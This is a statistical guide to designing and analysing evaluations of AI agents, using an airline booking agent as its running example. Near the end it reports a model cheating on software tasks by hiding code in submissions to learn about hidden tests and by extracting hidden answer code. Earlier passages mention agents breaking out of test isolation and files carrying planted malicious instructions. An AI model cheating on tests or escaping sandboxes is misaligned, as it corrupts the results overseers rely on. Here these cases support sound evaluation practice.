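In the extreme case, the agent has a 0.7 chance of success on its first attempt and then repeats whatever it did. The chance that all eight attempts succeed is then 0.7, whereas for independent trials it would be 0.7⁸, or about 0.06. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is also 0.7, so retries do not help this agent. A tester therefore learns no more from eight passes in a row than from one.

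Suppose an agent learns, and its success probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 over four attempts. Its average is 62.5%, but it succeeds 40% of the time for a new customer and 80% of the time for a regular one. The usual estimate of pass^k doesn't reflect this difference, because it treats every group of k trials as equivalent. Testers should report the success rate at each position in the sequence, and the share of sequences in which the first k attempts all succeed.

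For both figures, the independent unit is a whole sequence that starts with an empty memory. Ten sequences of 20 attempts contain 200 trials but provide only ten independent results at each position. If the success probability at a position is 0.5, the estimate of that probability has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents take part in psychology experiments, responding to between 16 and 200 stimuli in order. For some tests, *CogArena* accounts for the dependence between responses with an effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would carry the same information. For others, it uses a block bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling stretches of neighbouring responses together.

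Wu and colleagues designed their benchmark so that memory could build up without the final tests affecting one another. It has 20 invented users, each with 11 to 19 standing preferences, such as avoiding crowded events. The agent first helps each user with an average of about 28 everyday requests. These are sessions in the other sense, because the agent keeps its memory from one to the next. The transcript of each is added to a block of text that the agent sees in the next session. The user does not volunteer the preferences, so the agent has to ask about them.

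Wu and colleagues then freeze this text and start every test from the same copy, so nothing the agent does in one test can affect the next. In each test, the user is offline and the correct action depends on one of the preferences.

Across eight models, giving the agent the relevant preference raised its pass rate by 62 to 77 percentage points compared with its normal behaviour. Prompts that encouraged it to ask questions closed at most 15.5% of that gap. A long memory helped little here because the agents rarely asked for the information they would need later.

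The frozen copy lets testers separate two sources of variation. Repeating only the tests shows how consistently an agent uses what it remembers. To see how consistently it learns, testers have to repeat the earlier requests from an empty memory, because the agent may ask different questions the second time. The main experiment ran one sequence of earlier requests for each combination of user, model and prompt condition. Freezing the memory at several points, say after 0, 10 and 20 requests, would show how performance changes with experience.

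### Checks for dependence

A reset test checks whether anything remains from the previous trial. The tester compares the database, files and memory store with the original copy, then runs an agent that does nothing. If that agent passes, changes made by an earlier successful trial may still be in the environment, or the grader may be faulty.

Nguyen used a version of this check on the repair tasks, grading each one with the correct repair, which should pass, and with no repair, which should fail. One task passed without a repair, so Nguyen removed it. None of the 1,016 checks repeated on another machine or version of the test software gave a different result. These checks test the grader, but they could miss a difference in what the agent sees while it works.

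Testers also need to check whether an agent can get out of a trial's environment. Early versions of Nguyen's software passed their own isolation tests, but separate AI agents then attacked them and demonstrated nine serious weaknesses, one of which exposed a file on the host machine. An agent that can reach such a file might also find material from another trial.

Testers can match a cluster of failures to a shared cause, such as an outage or an update, if they record when each trial started and ended, its place in the order, and the model version and provider. Trial durations can also help to detect an overloaded machine. In Nguyen's largest experiment, another program began using the same graphics processor after about an hour. Overall, 6% of trials took more than four minutes, above the 5% that Nguyen had set in advance as a sign of overload.

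Another safeguard is to include an unchanged reference agent in every session. If its score falls along with the tested agent's, shared conditions are a likely cause. One of Nguyen's modified agents passed 118 of 512 trials, a pass rate 4.1 percentage points higher than the reference agent's in the same session. The gain would have been only 2.9 points if measured against the reference agent's result from an earlier session.

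However, a reference agent's score also varies by chance, which adds noise to the comparison. In another of Nguyen's sessions, five modified agents each passed between 22 and 25 of 96 trials, while the reference agent passed 19. That was the lowest of the reference agent's three totals on those tasks, so part of each apparent gain may have come from one unlucky result.

A reference agent built on a local model with fixed weights can reveal a change in the website or the grader, but not in a hosted model. To detect a change in a hosted model, the tester can use a method like the one Leshin and colleagues developed, which sends the same prompts at intervals and measures how much the distribution of answers has changed. To judge whether a difference between two dates could be due to chance, the method shuffles the answers between the dates many times and checks how often the shuffled sets differ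 as much.

With several sessions, the tester can estimate the session variance directly:

V ≈ variance of the session scores − W/(N × M)

Suppose five sessions of the invented 50-task benchmark, with ten trials per task in each, give scores of 58%, 61%, 63%, 59% and 64%. Their variance is 6.5 squared points. Trial noise accounts for 2.4, which leaves 4.1, or a standard deviation of about 2 points between sessions. Trial noise alone would produce a variance of 6.5 or more about 3% of the time. If the subtraction gives a negative number, as it does for Nguyen's two larger sessions, the usual estimate of V is zero, but with so few sessions the true value could be well above zero.

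## Designing an experiment that estimates both effects

Suppose the airline's vendor offers a new prompt that tells the booking agent to reread the policy before every change to the database. The airline wants to know how much the new prompt raises the success rate, and how reliable the agent is with each prompt. One experiment can answer both questions if the testers run the old and new prompts several times on each task, under the same conditions. Repeated trials with one prompt show how much the results vary by chance, and the testers can judge the difference between the prompts against that variation.

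### The question, the settings and the tasks

The testers have to decide at the start whether their claim covers only the tasks in the test or booking requests in general, because the general claim usually requires many more tasks. They also need a baseline. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, recommends choosing an appropriate baseline, settling on a specific type of analysis and running a pilot study. For the airline, the natural baseline is the vendor's current prompt. Comparing against a bare one-line prompt, which the airline would never use, would make the new prompt look better.

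Everything except the prompt should stay the same, including the temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more likely answer, so it either always passes or always fails a given question. This removes the noise between trials but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra trials cannot reduce that variance.

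If the vendor also proposes a larger token budget, the testers can run each prompt with each budget. Comparing the four settings shows whether the new prompt helps more when the agent has tokens to spare for rereading. With equal numbers of trials in all four settings, the standard error from trial noise is twice as large for this interaction as for the prompt's average effect, so estimating the interaction with the same precision takes four times as many trials.

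The testers also have to define success before they see any results. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026), government bodies from nine members of the International Network tested two models as agents in nine languages. For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the testers defined passes and fails for each type of scenario. If the user asked for something harmful, the agent passed only if it refused outright. If the request was harmless but a file contained a malicious instruction, an agent that refused the whole request failed.

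Some of the existing tests the exercise drew on used a language model to simulate the tools, so the same tool call could return different results. The team replaced these simulations with hand-written code to make comparisons across languages consistent. Hand-written tools would also reduce noise in the airline's experiment, though they may leave out oddities of the real booking system.

### Tuning on separate tasks

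The vendor probably tried several prompts before it settled on this one. If it picked the prompt that scored best on the test tasks, running new trials on those tasks would correct for lucky trials, but not for a prompt that happens to suit those tasks. Suppose ten prompts are equally good for booking requests in general, but the difference between any two of them varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. On a test of 50 tasks, the best-scoring prompt would still look about 2.3 points better than it is, no matter how many trials the testers ran.

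The remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and measure on another. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

Those proportions would not suit the airline. If it had 50 tasks, at most 15 would remain for the measurement, and by the calculation below it would need 47 trials per task with each prompt to detect a gain of 5 points, compared with 14 if it used all 50 tasks. According to the guide, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the tuning set is usually what matters. Testers who want to measure a difference should keep most of their tasks for the measurement, or write extra ones for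 tuning. Tasks that are versions of the same refund request should go into the same set, because otherwise the vendor would be tuning on near-copies of the test.

METR (2024) also recommends keeping tuning tasks separate from test tasks, in guidelines it describes as informed guesses. It treats a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the test tasks as a possible sign of overfitting, but the tuning tasks might just be easier. Testers can check by running the baseline on both sets. If the new prompt gains 12 points over the baseline on the tuning tasks but only 4 on the test tasks, overfitting is a more likely explanation than easier tasks.

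### Sessions and random order

The airline now has 50 test tasks and two prompts, and plans 14 trials of each task with each prompt, or 1,400 trials in total. The testers can spread these over seven sessions on different days, running two trials of each task with each prompt in every session. They shuffle each session's 200 trials before it starts.

If the server is slow on Tuesday, it affects both prompts, and if it affects them equally, the effect cancels out of the difference between them. Random order also protects against changes within a session, such as a server that slows down through the afternoon.

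Shuffling does not help when a disturbance affects one prompt more than the other. The new prompt makes the agent read more, so a slow server may push more of that prompt's trials past the time limit. If such disturbances make the difference between the prompts vary from session to session with variance Q, they add Q/7 to the variance of the result. The testers can estimate Q from seven sessions but not from one. Trials that run at the same time can also interfere with each other. For example, a setting that uses many more tokens may exhaust a shared rate limit and slow the other setting's trials.

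Before the main experiment, testers can enter the same prompt twice under two names. The two scores should be nearly equal, and a large difference points to a fault in the software. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. It adapts an earlier method by Kaplan that also used positive controls, which are changes already known to have an effect. For the booking agent, a positive control could be a policy document with the baggage rules removed. If the score on baggage tasks doesn't fall, the experiment is probably not measuring what the testers think it is.

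### Comparing the prompts task by task

The simplest analysis takes the pass rate with the new prompt on each task, subtracts the pass rate with the old one, and averages the differences over the tasks. Miller recommends this paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two settings of one agent. If testers draw M tasks at random from a larger set and run N trials of each task with each prompt,

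variance of the average difference = (ω² + W₁/N + W₂/N) / M

Here ω² is the variance of the prompt's true effect across tasks. It is zero if the new prompt helps equally on every task, and large if it helps on some and hurts on others. W₁ and W₂ are the average within-task variances with the old and new prompts. If the claim is only about these M tasks, the ω² term drops out, as the between-task variance does for a single score.

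Pairing cancels out the task difficulty that is common to both prompts. Suppose W is 0.11 with each prompt, the variance in task difficulty is 0.13, and the prompt's effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, so ω² = 0.0225. With five trials per prompt on each of 50 tasks, the estimated difference between prompts has a standard error of 3.6 points. With a separate random sample of 50 tasks for each prompt, it would be 7.8 points.

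According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, a 2025 study by Wang found that paired analysis can be several times more powerful. The benefit depends on how closely the two sets of results agree. The figures above imply a correlation of about 0.91 between the tasks' true success probabilities with the two prompts, which is plausible for a small change of wording. Miller's example for two different models assumes 0.5. A new scaffold may change the agent so much that the correlation is closer to 0.5 than to 0.91.

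Standard errors also need to account for related tasks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when grouping them by passage. In the airline's test, a family of near-identical refund requests should likewise count as one unit for claims about new requests.

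Standard errors often leave out a source of variation. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If errors in the estimate follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval based on a standard error that small would contain the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time.

### How many trials the experiment needs

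Testers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means that if the true effect has the size they are looking for, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it. The effect must then be about 2.8 times its standard error, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. In this report's notation, Miller's formula for the number of tasks is

M = 7.85 × (ω² + W₁/N + W₂/N) / δ²

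where 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding, and δ is the smallest effect the testers want to detect.

Take 50 tasks, W = 0.11 with each prompt, and δ = 0.05, or 5 points. For a claim about these 50 tasks, ω² drops out, and solving for N gives

N = 7.85 × 0.22 / (50 × 0.05²) ≈ 13.8

The testers therefore need 14 trials per task with each prompt, which is where the total of 1,400 comes from.

If the effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, the testers can't reliably detect a 5-point effect on booking requests in general by running more trials on the same 50 tasks. Even with unlimited trials, the standard error would be 15/√50, or 2.1 points, and the smallest effect they could reliably detect would be 5.9 points. The table shows how many tasks they would need to detect a 5-point effect on new tasks.

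| Trials per task with each prompt | Tasks needed | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 762 | 1,524 |
| 2 | 416 | 1,664 |
| 5 | 209 | 2,090 |
| 10 | 140 | 2,800 |
| 14 | 120 | 3,360 |

The accuracy of these numbers depends on the values used for W and ω², which is one reason to run a pilot study. The pilot can use the tuning tasks. To estimate ω², the testers run both settings several times on each task, calculate the variance of the differences between the settings' pass rates, and subtract the trial noise, (W₁ + W₂)/N. With 20 tasks and five trials each, the variance might be 0.0665 and the noise 0.044, which leaves 0.0225. But with so few tasks this estimate has a standard error of about 0.02, so the true value could be close to zero or twice as large. Doubling it would raise the number of tasks in the table from 209 to 280, so it is safer to plan with a pessimistic value.

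Comparing more settings also requires more trials. Four settings make six pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level could easily produce a false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, can correct for this with Holm's method. The smallest of the six p-values has to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails. To detect a 5-point difference at the strictest threshold, the testers would need 22 trials per task in each setting instead of 14.

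The new prompt may have an effect even if the experiment finds no significant difference. To claim that the prompts are equivalent, the testers have to choose a range beforehand, say 3 points either way, and show that the true difference lies within it. With 14 trials on each of the 50 tasks, the usual 90% interval for such a test extends 2.9 points either way, so the interval would fit within the range only if the measured difference were almost zero.

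### Nine runs for a two-point gain

Bjarnason and colleagues published a table of sample sizes for software-repair agents, based on their repeated runs of 500 tasks. When the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. When the standard deviation is 0.7 points, the smallest they observed, detecting a 1-point improvement takes only eight. The figures agree with the rule that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use.

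The airline test needs more runs, even to detect a larger effect, because it has a tenth as many tasks. With W = 0.11, the standard deviation of a run's score is about 1.5 points for 500 tasks and about 4.7 points for 50.

The table applies only to comparisons of agents on these 500 tasks, because its standard deviations come from rerunning the same tasks. A claim about software issues in general must also account for how the difference between two agents varies from task to task. If that variation has a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 76 runs of each agent instead of nine. No number of runs on 500 tasks would be enough to detect a 1-point improvement.

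For some large improvements, the table gives a single run per agent. One run is enough only if the testers already know the standard deviation, since they need at least two runs to estimate it.

### Dividing a budget between tasks and trials

For a claim about new tasks, the cheapest design by number of trials runs each task once with each prompt. Testers still have reasons to repeat tasks. Without repetition they cannot separate the noise between trials from differences in the prompt's effect, and they learn nothing about reliability. Writing a task, checking its answer and setting up its database also costs money. If a new task costs C times as much as one trial, and W is the same with both prompts, the best number of trials per task for each prompt is roughly

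N = √(C × W/ω²)

With W = 0.11 and ω² = 0.0225, this gives about five trials if a task costs as much as five trials, and ten if it costs as much as 20.

The two prompts can also have different numbers of trials, but equal numbers keep the sessions balanced, and unequal numbers may save little. If a trial with the new prompt costs four times as much as one with the old, the best design has twice as many trials with the old prompt as with the new, and its trials cost only 10% less than equal numbers would for the same precision.

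To measure reliability with pass^5, the testers need at least five trials per task, and more trials make the estimate much more precise. Suppose the agent has a 0.9 chance of passing each of the 50 tasks on any one trial, so that its pass^5 is 59%. As an estimate of reliability on these particular tasks, the result has a standard error of 7.0 points with five trials per task and 3.8 points with 14. The testers can calculate pass^5 for each task with both prompts and compare the results in pairs, as they do for the pass rates.

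They can also decide on the number of trials as the results come in. But if they test for a difference after each of five equal batches and stop as soon as it is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding trials until the intervals around the estimates reach a width fixed in advance, which does not favour stopping when the difference happens to look large. It also proposes declaring a difference only if the two intervals do not overlap, which is stricter than testing at the 5% level. With equal standard errors, two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference is significant at about the 0.6% level, and the rule makes no use of pairing.

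### Smaller sets of tasks

Some teams test an agent so often that they cannot run the whole benchmark each time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. A full run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The study used 287 earlier runs to choose questions and fit statistical models, and 287 later runs to test how well a partial run could reproduce the full score.

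With 200 questions picked at random, the estimate was off by 1.79 points on average. A fixed set chosen to cover the range of difficulty reduced the error to 1.40 points. Adaptive testing, which picks each question based on the agent's earlier answers in the same run, was the most accurate method. The version that describes the agent by several abilities instead of one was off by 1.03 points.

She and Lin nevertheless deployed fixed sets because these were simpler to operate and let developers compare results on the same questions across runs. Being able to compare the same questions matters for the airline's experiment, which depends on pairing, because adaptive testing could give the two prompts different questions.

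On 299 runs of five other families of agents, the fixed set of 200 questions also had a lower average error than 200 random questions, 1.47 points compared with 1.86. The questions could be chosen without a long history of runs, since a set based on 14 runs from a single day had an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as one based on four weeks of runs.

These errors are distances from the same run's full score, which is itself noisy. If W were 0.11, the score from a full run of 519 questions would typically differ from the agent's true average on them by about 1.5 points. She and Lin also acknowledge that they did not measure how often a partial run would miss a real decline. The study therefore supports using small fixed sets for routine monitoring, but it doesn't show that they can detect a 2-point effect of a new prompt.

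Historical caching, another method in the study, seems especially unsuitable for elicitation. It saves trials by reusing the old result for any question that the agent has nearly always passed or nearly always failed. But a better tool may be valuable because it lets the agent do tasks it always failed before, and the cache would still record them as failures. Caching was also less accurate than random sampling in the study, with an error of 1.54 points when it ran 69% of the questions, compared with 0.93 points for random sampling at 67%.

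### One model for all the results

A balanced experiment needs little more than the paired differences. If some trials are missing, or if the testers want to estimate the effects of tasks, sessions and prompts together, they can fit a statistical model to all the trials at once:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βE + uᵢ + vᵢE + sⱼ

The left side is the log-odds of success, which rescales a probability between 0 and 1 to a number with no upper or lower limit. E is 0 for the old prompt and 1 for the new one, so β is the effect of elicitation. The term uᵢ is how much easier or harder task i is than average, vᵢ lets the effect of the new prompt vary by task, and sⱼ is the shift in session j. Testers can add another term if the session shift differs between prompts.

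The effect β is measured in log-odds, so a prompt with the same β for every task can still raise their success rates by different numbers of percentage points. If β is 0.5 and vᵢ is zero, a task with a 50% chance of success rises to 62%, one at 90% rises to 94%, and one at 5% rises to 8%. To get the average gain in points, the testers use the statistical model to predict each task's success probability with each prompt, then average the differences. For a claim about new tasks, they also have to allow for the spread of uᵢ and vᵢ among tasks they have not seen.

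Fitting each task separately would fail for some tasks. If an agent passes all 14 trials of a task, for example, its observed pass rate is 100%, which corresponds to infinite log-odds. A hierarchical model avoids this by assuming that the task terms come from a common distribution and estimating its spread from all the tasks. Each estimate then moves towards the average, and moves further if the task has few trials. As a simple illustration, suppose the other tasks average 60% and carry as much weight as four trials. A task with five passes in five trials would get an estimate of 82%, and one with 20 passes in 20 trials would get 93%.

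NIST uses models of this family, called generalized linear mixed models, to estimate how much of the variance comes from each source and how difficult each question is. A Bayesian version also needs a prior distribution for each quantity, which describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. HiBayES, which appeared in May 2025 on the AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* blog, is a framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluations. Fitting a Bayesian model produces distributions of plausible values, which testers can use to find, for example, the probability that the new prompt gains at least 3 points. With only two or three sessions, the prior for the spread between sessions can strongly affect the answer, so testers should repeat the analysis with a different prior.

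*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used HiBayES to check whether ending an evaluation early would change its conclusions. For each item, the main analysis subtracted the average score in the shortened run from the average score in the full run of 2,000 trials, then fitted a Bayesian model to the differences. The airline could compare its prompts in the same way. In that study, however, the shortened run was part of the full run, so chance would make their scores differ less than scores from two separate experiments.

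### Crashes, time-outs and refusals

Some trials will end without a clear pass or fail, and the testers need rules for these before the experiment starts. If 4% of trials with the new prompt and 1% with the old one are unusable, the difference between the prompts could change by up to 5 points depending on how those trials would have ended, which is as large as the effect the airline is looking for. A provider's error caused the same problem in Starace's comparison of scaffolds.

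A reasonable rule for crashes is to discard a trial's result and rerun the trial when the log shows a fault outside the agent, such as a failed server, regardless of which prompt it used or whether it was about to succeed. If testers look for faults only in failed trials, they rerun some failures but no successes, which raises the score. The rule should also set a maximum number of reruns and specify how to score trials that reach it.

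How to score a time-out depends on what the limit represents and why the trial exceeded it. If the airline's customers would give up after ten minutes, a trial that takes eleven is a failure. If the trial ran late because another program was using the test machine, the testers should rerun it.

The joint testing exercise marked a trial as "NA" when no defined outcome fitted, for example after a technical failure. Its pass rate divides by all tasks, so these trials lower the rate, but its measure of disagreement between human and model graders leaves them out. Seah and colleagues define both measures explicitly, so readers can see how each treats the missing results.

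Refusals are harder to classify. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports on 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. METR's 2024 guidelines for estimating dangerous abilities treat ethical refusals as spurious failures, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. Testers may fix the cause and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. An airline testing a customer service agent should count a refusal as a failure, because the customer would experience it as one.

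The METR guidelines also warn testers not to use their discretion over exclusions to lower the total score. This warning protects against a developer who wants a model to look harmless. In a comparison of two prompts, discretion can favor either prompt, so whoever classifies doubtful trials should not know which prompt produced them.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a result

An agent may also pass by breaking the rules of the test. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

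METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The table shows the estimate under each treatment of cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
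| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR also believes that the prompt and the wording of the task can influence how often a model cheats. Elicitation can therefore affect cheating, and the rule for scoring cheating can create or hide a difference between settings. Suppose the agent passes 50% of trials honestly with either prompt, but passes another 5% by cheating with the old prompt and another 15% with the new one. If cheating counts as success, the score is 10 points higher with the new prompt. If cheating counts as failure, the scores are the same. If the testers discard the trials with cheating,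 the score is about 6 points higher with the new prompt, because honest passes make up a larger share of the remaining trials.

For the airline, a booking that breaks the fare rules is a failure, so the second rule fits. But that rule doesn't show what the agent could have done without the shortcut. To find that out, the testers have to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks with both prompts.

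### What to report

In its 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. The International Network's guide recommends preregistration, in which the testers agree on the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start work with the model. For an experiment like the airline's, the final report should include:

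- the exact settings compared, with the model version, provider, prompts, tools, temperature and limits on tokens, time and answers;
- the tasks used for tuning and for measurement, and whether the claim extends to other tasks;
- the settings that the testers tried and discarded, including changes that did not help;
- the number of trials per task, the dates of the sessions and the method of ordering the trials;
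- the number of passes for each task, setting and session, from which readers can calculate pass@1, pass^k and the within-task variance;
- the paired difference with its confidence interval, and an estimate of how much the effect varies across tasks;
- the number of crashes, time-outs, refusals and cheating attempts in each setting, with the result under each reasonable way of scoring them.
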